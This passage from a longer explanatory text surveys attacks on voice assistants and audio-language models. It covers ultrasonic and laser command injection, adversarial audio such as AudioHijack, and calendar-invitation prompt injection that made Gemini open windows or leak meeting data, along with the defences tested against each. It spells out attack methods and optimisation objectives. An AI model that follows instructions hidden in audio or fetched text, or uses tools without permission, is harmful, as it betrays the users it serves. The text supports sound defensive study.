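Zhang and colleagues tested two common types of microphone, and both recovered a test tone from ultrasound. They then compared the acoustic features of the word "Hey", as received, with those of the original recording. The distortion score was 3.1 when a phone played the word aloud and 7.6 when it arrived by ultrasound. Speech recognition generally works at scores below 8.

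### What DolphinAttack achieved

The team tested 16 device models and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. Its commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The team counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word, so the distances below are for correct transcription, not completed actions.

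| Device | Greatest distance for the wake phrase | Greatest distance for a command |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s (Siri) | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo (Alexa) | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Nexus 7 (Google Now) | 87 cm | 88 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge (S Voice) | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus (Siri) | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Not applicable | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus (Siri) | 2 cm | Failed |

The range depended mainly on the microphone and its circuits. Siri ran on both the best and the worst device in the table, while two iPhones of the same model gave similar results. Background noise also mattered. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise. The ranges were measured in a laboratory, with the device facing a large ultrasonic speaker. A portable version built around a phone reached 27 cm.

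Loudspeakers distort sound too, which limits how loudly an attacker can play the ultrasound. At high power, the speaker turns some of it back into a command that people nearby can hear.

### Laser light instead of sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) got round the distance limit with a laser. They aimed it at the opening over a device's microphone and varied the beam's brightness in step with the sound wave of a spoken command. The microphone's output followed the brightness as if it were sound. This attack needs neither a carrier nor a squared term, because the brightness already varies at the frequencies of speech.

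The team tested 17 devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. An attack generally counted as successful if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. A laser no more powerful than an ordinary laser pointer worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were less sensitive, and even a stronger laser worked only up to 10 metres on an iPhone XR and 5 metres on two Android phones.

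In a separate test over a shorter distance, the team sent commands from a bell tower through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home in a fourth-floor office 75 metres away.

The laser needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, so a closed curtain should block it. The success rate can also drop sharply with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

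Two long-known physical effects could explain why a microphone responds to light. In the photoelectric effect, light striking a semiconductor chip produces a current, which the microphone's circuit could process as sound. In the photoacoustic effect, which Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880, light that varies in strength makes a material vibrate.

To find out how laser light produces a signal in a microphone, Sugawara and colleagues opened one and lit its parts one at a time. The chip gave the strongest signal, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. But light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that sound normally moves, still produced a signal, so at least two mechanisms were at work in that microphone. The team suspected that the light made the diaphragm vibrate but did not prove it. They also could not say how much each mechanism contributed when the laser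 entered an intact device, or whether other microphones behaved the same way.

### Portable sources and tabletops

By 2018, other researchers had extended the ultrasonic attack to 7.62 metres, but they needed 61 speakers. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reached a similar distance with equipment that fits in a small travel bag. An acoustic metamaterial is a solid structure whose internal channels block some frequencies of sound and strengthen others. The one used in this attack suppressed the audible leakage and concentrated the ultrasound. It increased the speakers' average range from 2.72 to 8.85 metres.

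At 8.85 metres, the ultrasound attack had an average success rate of 76% across twelve devices. These included four iPhones (from the 12 to the 14 Pro), a fifth-generation Echo Dot, and older Samsung and Google phones. The rest ran Xiaomi's XiaoAI or Huawei's Xiaoyi. When people walked briskly with a phone in a pocket, the distance at which at least half the attempts worked fell to 4.1 metres. Walls, windows and curtains remain a serious obstacle to ultrasound, whereas the laser can pass through glass.

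Ultrasound can also travel through a table to a phone lying on it. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attached a small transmitter to the underside of the table, where objects on top hardly affect the signal. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, so the parts of a spoken command drift out of step over a longer distance. According to their formula for a thin plate, speed rises with the square root of frequency, so the 25.4 kHz tone in the earlier example would travel about 1.6% faster than the 24.6 kHz tone. Liu and colleagues altered the command in advance to compensate for the drift.

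They tested the iPhone 12 and 13, Samsung's Galaxy S6 and S24, Huawei's Mate X6 and Google's Pixel 3, but did not specify which assistant ran on each phone. The median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and at least 82.8% for commands. The rate for waking the assistant was at most 74% with SurfingAttack, a 2020 tabletop attack that did not compensate for the drift. The new attack still worked half the time at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material, compared with 45 to 110 cm for SurfingAttack. Thicker tables weakened the new attack. With a strong signal, its success rate fell from 84% on a 10 mm wooden board to about 33% on a 20 mm one. The attacker also needs access to the table beforehand.

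Ordinary loudspeakers can now also produce such signals. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used them in *Sirens' Whisper* to send long spoken prompts to language models that accept speech.

Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, attacked other recent devices to test a defence, including an iPhone 16 Pro with Siri on iOS 18, a Pixel 8 Pro with Google Assistant on Android 14, a HomePod mini with Siri, an Echo Dot with Alexa, and Xiaomi and Huawei devices. All these results predate any changes the companies have made to their assistants in 2026.

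### Defences, their evidence and their costs

| Defence | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone that rejects ultrasound | The iPhone 6 Plus resisted commands in 2017 | Requires new hardware |
| Detector for traces of the squared term | 14 of 14 clips correct in 2017, but poor results on four phones in 2025 | Depends on the microphone |
| Comparison across microphones | Over 90% success reported against ultrasound | Needs the separate signal from each microphone |
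| Ultrasonic jamming by the phone | Blocked over 98% of attacks | Constant output at 18 kHz |
| Metamaterial cover | Blocked over 93% of ultrasonic attacks from half a metre | Bulky, and blocks useful ultrasound |
| Speaker recognition | Synthetic voices defeated it on all four phones and tablets tested in 2020 | Little protection on shared speakers |
| Confirmation of risky commands | Failed where a lock allowed unlimited guesses | An extra step for the user |

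A filter has to act before the squared term arises. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed microphones that suppress ultrasound, and a circuit that would detect a modulated carrier and subtract the recovered speech, but they built neither. The iPhone 6 Plus result suggests that a microphone can be resistant, but it isn't a test of a particular design. For lasers, Sugawara and colleagues proposed but did not test an opaque barrier that sound can travel around. Shielding only the chip would not be enough, because the diaphragm also responded to light.

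A detector can look for the distortion left by the m(t)² term, which makes the sound wave lopsided because a square is never negative. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector only on clips of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", which made the test easy. Even a detector with 81% accuracy would get all 14 clips right about one time in 19. Ning, He and colleagues later rebuilt LipRead, a 2018 detector that measures lopsidedness among other features. It was right more than 90% of the time on five phones but less than 63.3% of the time on four others, including the iPhone 14 Pro. Ning, Wang and Tang found that the measured lopsidedness of the same command differed by up to 81% between devices, so a threshold that suits one phone may fail on another. Both retests come from researchers with a competing approach, but the explanation fits the large differences between devices in 2017. A laser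 command doesn't depend on the squared term, so it need not leave this distortion.

Another defence is to compare the signals from a device's microphones. A voice in the room reaches them at slightly different times, and a system called EarArray checks whether the differences fit a voice. A narrow laser beam is even easier to detect this way, because it reaches only one microphone. The assistants that Sugawara and colleagues attacked evidently did not check for this. The team did not test such a check against lasers, and warned that a wide beam could reach every microphone at once. Makers of smart speakers also restrict access to the audio, so outsiders can't easily add the check themselves.

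The jamming defence, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same squared term as the attack. The phone constantly plays a weak ultrasonic signal, which the microphone's filter normally removes. When an attack arrives, the squared term also multiplies this signal by the attacker's carrier, adding audible-range interference to the command. Ordinary speech is unaffected. The team varied the frequency and timing of the attacks but did not redesign them to get around the jamming. The 18 kHz output is also a problem because children can hear frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz, which Zhang and colleagues avoided for that reason.

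MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed cover that fits over the microphone. It contains small cavities that absorb ultrasound by resonating, much as the air in a bottle resonates at one pitch. A single cavity absorbs only a narrow band, but three placed very close together absorb frequencies from 16 to 40 kHz. The cover stopped every ultrasonic attack at the distances where earlier studies had succeeded, but those studies used other devices, so some of these attacks might have failed even without the cover. A few attacks from half a metre got through, which shows that at least some of the newer devices are vulnerable.

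With the cover on, the devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in the test. The cover also disrupts altered recordings that people can hear. It blocked all the light from a laser pointer, but the team measured only the light and did not try to send commands. Ning, Wang and Tang acknowledge that the cover is bulky, can interfere with features that use ultrasound to sense gestures or nearby objects, and doesn't stop attackers who adapt their frequencies.

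Attackers can get past speaker recognition by imitating the owner's voice. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, and 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also woke it. Sugawara and colleagues found that phones checked the speaker's voice only during the wake phrase, so the command could be in any voice. Smart speakers blocked unfamiliar voices from making purchases but not from unlocking doors. Imitation has since become easier, and a system that Liu and colleagues built needs only about five seconds of the owner's speech.

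Requiring confirmation blocks malicious commands however they were sent, as it does for instructions hidden in images, but only if the confirmation step is secure. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before requiring the phone app. A popular smart lock connected to Google Assistant had no limit on wrong PINs, so Sugawara and colleagues had a synthetic voice read out PINs at 13 seconds each. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 36 hours. Some garage-door openers required no PIN. Having the device ask a simple random question might stop an attacker who can't hear it through a window, though the team did not test this.

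The cars in the study also had a safeguard that did not depend on voice. The team could unlock a Tesla by voice command but could not start it without the key nearby. The team could unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted out of "Park".

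## Altered recordings that take over speech models

An attacker can also alter a recording before it reaches an AI system, which requires no ultrasound or laser. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recognizer transcribe any phrase they chose, using altered speech recordings that sounded almost the same as the originals.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns sound into text, with full knowledge of its internals. They took 100 recordings from a public collection and picked ten wrong phrases for each. They counted only exact transcriptions, and the attack succeeded for every pair. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording. A difference of D decibels corresponds to an amplitude ratio of 10^(D/20), so the peak amplitude of such a perturbation is about 2.8% of the recording's.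 They compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They invited readers to listen to samples but did not run a listening test.

DeepSpeech divides sound into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. The software then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb". Many sequences of frames reduce to the same phrase, and the training loss takes all of them into account. The attacker uses that loss, ℓ, with the phrase they want, t, in place of the correct one:

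minimise ‖δ‖² + c·ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here x is the recording, δ is the perturbation, and c sets the balance between keeping δ quiet and making the attack succeed. The program also limits the loudness of δ and lowers the limit each time it finds a solution, until it can't find another.

A single FGSM step could make a transcription wrong but could not make the model produce a phrase the attacker had chosen. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the calculation of acoustic features and the many steps inside the network, which make the output far from linear. The near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda image is therefore not enough to explain these attacks.

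Some goals required louder changes than others:

| Goal | Average perturbation, relative to the recording | Equivalent peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Turn classical music into a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Produce 50 characters of text per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Turn speech into an empty transcript | Below −45 dB | Below 0.6% |

A little random noise was enough to undo the quietest of these perturbations. Carlini and Wagner made versions that withstood noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 decibels louder to survive noise and about 15 decibels louder to survive compression. None of their recordings still worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, so the attack mainly threatened systems that receive sound as a file.

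### How audio-language models take in sound

DeepSpeech produces only a transcript, which can do harm if a person or program acts on it. Early voice chatbots passed such a transcript to a language model. Most newer audio-language models process the sound directly, in one of three ways.

In the most common speech model design, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words. A second design compares each list with a fixed codebook and keeps only the index of the nearest entry, called an audio token. Hybrid models use both methods. In all three designs, the language model receives the converted sound in the same input sequence as the user's typed or spoken request, so a recording meant as data can also work as an instruction.

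Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present an attack called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker alters a recording that a user later asks a model to process, for example to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker can't see or change the user's request but does know the model's internals, as anyone can when the developer has released its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

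### How AudioHijack works

The attacker alters a recording so that the model starts its reply with words the attacker chose, such as a sentence agreeing to search the web for something. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so after producing that sentence, it tends to continue as if the user had asked for the search. The method therefore works even on models that can't follow spoken instructions.

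In slightly simplified notation, the program looks for the altered recording x̂ that solves

minimise E over c of [ L(M(x̂, c), r) ] + α·‖x̂ − x∗h‖ + β·max(κ − W, 0)

M(x̂, c) is the model's reply to the recording x̂ and a request c, and L measures how far that reply is from r, the reply the attacker wants. The other two terms, weighted by α and β, concern how the recording sounds and how much it influences the reply.

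Audio tokens make it hard to calculate a gradient. Suppose a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. Sounds with the values 0.30 and 0.31 both become token 0, so the slope is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the sound. AudioHijack uses the actual nearest entry to run the model, but substitutes a randomized blend that favours nearer entries to calculate the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had used a similar substitution to defeat image defences.

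Since the attacker doesn't know the request, the program trains the recording on many different ones and minimises the average loss, E. This is expectation over transformation again, with requests in place of camera angles. Chen and colleagues used 100 requests for training and 100 others for testing. On one model, Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings trained on just one text request and one spoken one succeeded 18% to 65% of the time with unseen requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while those trained on many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

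The last term increases the model's attention to the recording. Attention here means the weight a model gives to each earlier part of its input when it predicts the next word. In failed attacks, the model had given most of the weight to the user's request. The program therefore adds a penalty whenever W, the share of attention on the recording, falls below a minimum κ. The penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings trained on a single pair of requests, but by only 1 to 14 points for those trained on many, so most of the improvement came from varied training.

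The middle term makes the change sound like reverberation. In a room, a listener hears a sound together with weaker, delayed copies reflected off the walls. AudioHijack adds such copies to each short piece of the recording and adjusts them until they steer the model. In the formula, x∗h is the original recording with ordinary room echo, and the penalty keeps the altered version close to it.

### Results on unseen requests

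Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways:

- claim that the recording was empty or that they could not process audio
- refuse the user's request
- state a falsehood
- pass on a phishing link
- adopt a persona, such as a pirate
- use a tool without permission

The study tested the first five kinds on every model in 13,000 trials, and three language models judged whether the misbehaviour had occurred. Average success ranged from 84% to 94%. Only three of the models could use tools, and their average success ranged from 79% for a chained task to 96% for a web search, the lowest and highest averages reported for the whole study.

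SpeechGPT was a clear exception to these averages. It misbehaved in only 15% to 42% of trials, probably because it has just 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker few ways to change its input. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, by Hou, He and colleagues, also reports large differences among five models tested against four kinds of malicious audio.

The attack works less often on longer recordings. When the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model responded that it could not process the audio in 97% of trials. With 15 altered seconds in a ten-minute clip, the rate was 58%, though altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. The team did not repeat this test with tools.

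### From a transcript to an action

In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker has to write the whole phrase in advance, and a separate program decides what to do with it. In AudioHijack, the attacker only has to start the model's reply, because the model can fill in details the attacker doesn't know. In the chained task, for example, the model had to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker, who couldn't have included them in a fixed transcript.

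Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's sentence for this task in 89% of trials but completed both steps in only 59%, mostly because it often requested the user's confirmation before sending the email. By contrast, Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model, carried out one web search slightly more often (91%) than it produced the exact sentence (89%).

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed two- or four-second noises that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". They measured only the words the model output. Every attempt succeeded when they fed the noise in as a file, but they gave the model no other input. They acknowledged that the test left out safeguards such as a password check before a payment.

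### Commercial agents and released models

Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They prepared the recordings using local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent the recordings to the companies' APIs. The researchers themselves had defined the tools the agents could use, including web search, downloads, a calendar and email.

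| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Uses a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The team used only attacks that had already succeeded on the local copies, 50 for each misbehaviour, so a new attack would probably have a lower success rate. But an attacker could also select attacks on local copies without alerting anyone, as with the road signs of Morgulis and colleagues.

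Released weights make this possible. The first two agents are versions of models that anyone can download. Voxtral Small has a different language model from the local Voxtral-Mini but uses the same audio encoder, which was enough for many attacks to transfer. Making Voxtral Small reproduce an exact web address was much harder. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes another attack that depends on a model's weights. It tests the attack mainly on Qwen2-Audio and leaves open how well it would work without access to the model's weights.

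Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models. Lead author Meng Chen says such models are much harder to attack (*Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks*, AI Nexus Daily, 2026, reposted from IEEE Spectrum). But closed models often contain open-source parts, such as audio encoders, and Chen's team is investigating whether an attacker could target those.

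### Whether people would notice

Unlike ultrasound, the altered audio can be heard, and it sounds like an ordinary recording with some added echo. News coverage nevertheless described it as undetectable, and CyberInsider ran the headline *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*.

Chen and colleagues assessed the altered recordings with computed scores rather than human listeners. AudioHijack, which adds echo, scored better than two methods that add noise. For speech, its signal was 29.3 decibels stronger than the distortion, compared with 22.2 and 9.9 for the other two methods. Its automatic speech-quality rating was 3.16, compared with 2.23 and 1.18. But the team compared AudioHijack's recordings with versions that already had natural echo, not with the untouched originals. The scores therefore support the claim that the results resemble recordings made in an echoing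 room. They can't show that a listener who knows the original would miss the difference, or that the echo would seem natural in a studio recording.

### Playing the sound through the air

The published AudioHijack tests used only digital files. According to AI Nexus Daily, Chen says later, unpublished experiments injected the audio into a live voice chat. Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, cautions in the same article that compression and other processing could weaken the signal in practice.

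Sadasivan and colleagues added random time shifts, background noise and gaps in the sound during optimization so that their noises would work when played through loudspeakers. They report that the noises also affected Qwen2-Audio through the air, whereas Carlini and Wagner's recordings could not affect DeepSpeech that way. The attack still required the model's weights.

An attacker can also talk over the user. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested spoken instructions that overlapped with the user's speech and were processed to make a model more likely to pick them up and follow them. In simulated tasks with 11 audio-capable agents, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro. Google has not released that model's weights, so keeping weights secret does not protect a model from every kind of malicious audio.

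### Defences against altered recordings

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model about injected instructions and showing it examples reduced the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points, except when the attack aimed to produce refusals or phishing links. Asking the model whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. It missed nearly all the false refusals, since a polite refusal looks like something a model might say anyway.

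Another detection method distorts the recording, such as by filtering or resampling it, and checks whether the model's output changes sharply. This had worked for speech recognizers, whose adversarial examples tend to be fragile. Against AudioHijack, it scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding some of the audio tokens worked better, at 0.71 to 0.85, but still made too many errors for a security check. The team did not report how often the attack still worked after the distortions, so MP3 compression or a phone line might still stop some attacks.

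The best detector, which used the model's attention, caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The 98% figure depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of harmless and altered recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service where one recording in 1,000 is malicious would get about 20 false alarms for every attack caught.

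The team also tested an adaptive attack, which pulled the model's attention towards the recording less strongly. The detector caught only 69% of recordings altered this way, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Running the detector requires access to the model's internals, so most developers who rent a model through a programming interface can't use it.

Those developers can still restrict what happens after the model replies. Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum that the study tested direct interactions with the model, and that Microsoft offers developers tools for adding further protection. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation blocked many of the chained attacks, although nobody had added those requests as a defence.

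*Piggybacking on Perception* proposes handling overlapping speech by separating the voices and checking whether they are consistent. This reduced successful attacks more than warnings in the prompt did, but it raised more false alarms when many people were talking, which is common in the meetings users ask these models to transcribe.

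## A calendar invitation that controls a voice assistant

AudioHijack requires a model's weights to calculate how to alter a recording. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that took over Google's Gemini assistants with ordinary text, and for which the attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. The researchers wrote instructions into the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule or inbox, these instructions could make it open a window, turn on a boiler or stream video from the user's phone. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

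### From the invitation to the window

Gemini's assistants combined several language-model agents. An orchestrator handled the conversation with the user, planned the work and started specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls connected devices. Google designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start another agent and each agent returned only its output, keeping its working material private.

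The window attack got past both restrictions:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title, and Google Calendar adds it to the victim's schedule.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent fetches the titles and returns them to the orchestrator. The attacker's title tells Gemini to wait until the user says something like "thank you", and then to open the window through Google Home.
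4. Gemini lists the events, and the victim thanks it.
5. The orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which opens the window.

The delay in the third step was essential. According to Yair's later account, Google's protections stopped injected text from immediately starting an unrelated agent. But the text stayed in the conversation, and the orchestrator acted on it when the user next spoke. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this trick earlier, calling it delayed tool invocation.

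The attack also depends on the victim's settings and home. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues assumed that most people keep the default setting but did not check. A stricter setting does not protect against a spouse, colleague or former friend the calendar already recognises. The victim also needs a connected window, which fewer people have than a calendar. The team filmed its attacks but did not report how many attempts failed.

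### Why Gemini followed the invitation

The developer's instructions (s), the user's request (u) and any text that a tool has fetched (d) reach the language model as one sequence. From this sequence, the model calculates

P(next token | s, u, d)

This is the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all three. Markers show where each part begins, and a model trained to give priority to s and u tends to do so, but training doesn't guarantee it. The calculation doesn't check whether a sentence in d is authorized to start a tool, and an attacker can imitate the markers, as the researchers did in their invitations. Instructions hidden in images work for the same reason.

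Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the data, so nothing in the data can become a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) concludes that blocking this whole class of attacks will take "some new fundamental science of LLMs".

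Training a model to ignore every instruction in fetched text would make it less useful, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. For example, someone might ask an assistant to prepare for a meeting as the invitation describes. The training also wouldn't stop attacks that use false statements instead of instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for an online marketplace. The order record permits a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer's evidence will refund too much.

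Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. For example, a buyer may say why they want a refund, but the order record determines the amount. Similarly, a calendar invitation may set the time of a meeting but may not control the windows. A program can't always apply this definition, because the user often hasn't said who may decide what.

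### Fourteen scenarios and how the researchers rated them

Nassi and colleagues described 14 scenarios and rated their risk with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each attack's impact on the victim's finances, daily life, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four scores. They rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker.

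The window attack requires only a laptop (3) and a graduate's computer skills (2). The attacker can attack at any time (3), needs the victim's email address (2), can prepare in less than a day (3) and relies on a common request by the user (2). Going by these descriptions, the average score is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The impact is critical because someone could photograph the victim at home through the open window. A burglar could also climb in, which the team rated one step lower.

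| Risk | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive replies, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

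The study rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but its list shows 10 of 14, or 71%. Three of the 14 were not new demonstrations. The team rated phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks it had carried out, and took disinformation from Rehberger's earlier work. Excluding these three changes the share little, to 8 of 11, or 73%.

The six scores behind the "very likely" rating measure how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out or have done so. Anyone with a laptop could send the invitation, but a burglar would also have to know that the house has a connected window and be nearby when it opens. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which weaknesses a company should fix first, but they don't predict how many users will become victims.

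### Google's fixes and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Its reply, printed in the study, calls the scenarios "theoretical", which is an odd description of attacks that the researchers had filmed on working products. But Google also sped up its work on defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five of them, in addition to training the model itself:

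- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them
- reminders to the model, placed around the content, to keep to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links and external images
- requests for the user's confirmation before risky actions
- notices telling users when Gemini has blocked an attack

Google reran the researchers' attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked, but published no success rates.

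Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, then tried to get past them. In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), he reports that Gemini refused the old delayed instruction in every attempt. He found another way in through Android notifications, which Gemini can read aloud. Anyone able to send the victim a WhatsApp, Slack or text message could therefore put text into the victim's conversation with Gemini.

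By trial and error, Yair worked out that Gemini apparently checked whether the user's "yes" made sense as an answer to its own last message. He got Gemini to ask the victim a harmless question along with a request for permission to open the window, and to put the request in a form the victim would not understand or hear. The victim said "yes" to the harmless question, and Gemini treated it as permission. As in the three researchers' first study, the attack opened windows and started video calls. It also saved false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which they had not managed before.

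SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier now stopped it.

The second attack also casts doubt on the right-hand column of the table. Nassi and colleagues estimated those ratings without testing them, assuming that an attacker facing a full set of defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of expensive processors and months of preparation. These assumptions give a likelihood score of 7/6 ≈ 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise it to 1.33, and the six threats rated medium would become high. Yair got around Google's defences within six months of the first report by observing how Gemini responded. His success doesn't disprove the estimate, because Google's defences were not identical to the set it assumed.

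### Other calendar attacks in 2026

Two more cases became public in early 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo placed a request in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini could leak details of private meetings. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) explains that Google's separate detection model missed the text because it looked harmless. A request to summarise someone's meetings is suspicious only if the wrong person makes it. Google has since fixed the flaw.

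The other case involved Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that acts on web pages for the user. The Decoder describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to make the agent steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. The visible part of the invitation contained ordinary meeting details. The instructions were further down, in a format that Comet used for its own internal messages, so that the model would give them higher priority. The 1Password browser extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and anything running in the browser could use it during that time. A shorter unlock period would have limited the damage even if the model had followed the instructions.

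### Trained resistance, classifiers and confirmation

In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes, about 3% of all attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met rules for concealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. A model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its general ability did.

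Even a 0.5% success rate can be too high for an assistant with access to email. At that rate, 1,000 messages to different people would produce about five successes, and sending 1,000 invitations takes hardly more effort than sending one. The competition made the attackers' work easier by showing them the entire conversation, which someone who sends an invitation can't see. But a determined attacker can practise on their own account, as all the researchers in these cases could.

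Classifiers work best against text that looks like an instruction. Zhang and colleagues built 90 test cases like the refund example and wrote 1,343 attacks for them, each using a single kind of argument. They then ran the attacks on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1:

| Defence | Kind of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All kinds | 17.0% |
| Detecting and removing injected text | Telling the agent what to do | 2.4% |
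| Detecting and removing injected text | Misstating what a value means | 9.5% |
| Detecting and removing injected text | Misstating the current facts | 12.1% |
| Restricting which tools the agent may call, and how | All kinds | 15.4% |

The detector stopped most direct orders, but false statements were several times as likely to succeed against it. This gap remained when the team rewrote the attacks to avoid detection. Restricting the agent's tools hardly helped, because the agent issues an inflated refund with the same tool as a correct one. Such a restriction would work much better against the window attack, where a question about the calendar leads the assistant to use a tool unrelated to calendars.

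Yair's second attack shows that a spoken "yes" can be worthless as confirmation. The app would protect users better if it displayed its own message naming the device and the action, and if text from the model could not alter or hide that message. Checking a screen is inconvenient while driving or cooking, though, and people who have to confirm everything may stop reading the messages.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest running each request twice, with and without the fetched text. If the actions differ, the assistant would ask the user to confirm. In the window example, only the run with the invitation would try to open anything. The second run requires extra computation, and many legitimate requests would trigger a question, since an assistant often has to read a message before it can choose an action.

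All of these defences need continual testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* says that Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and that Google generates variations on each newly discovered attack to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. Gavish reports that this has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures for either claim.

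### Fixing the plan before reading the data

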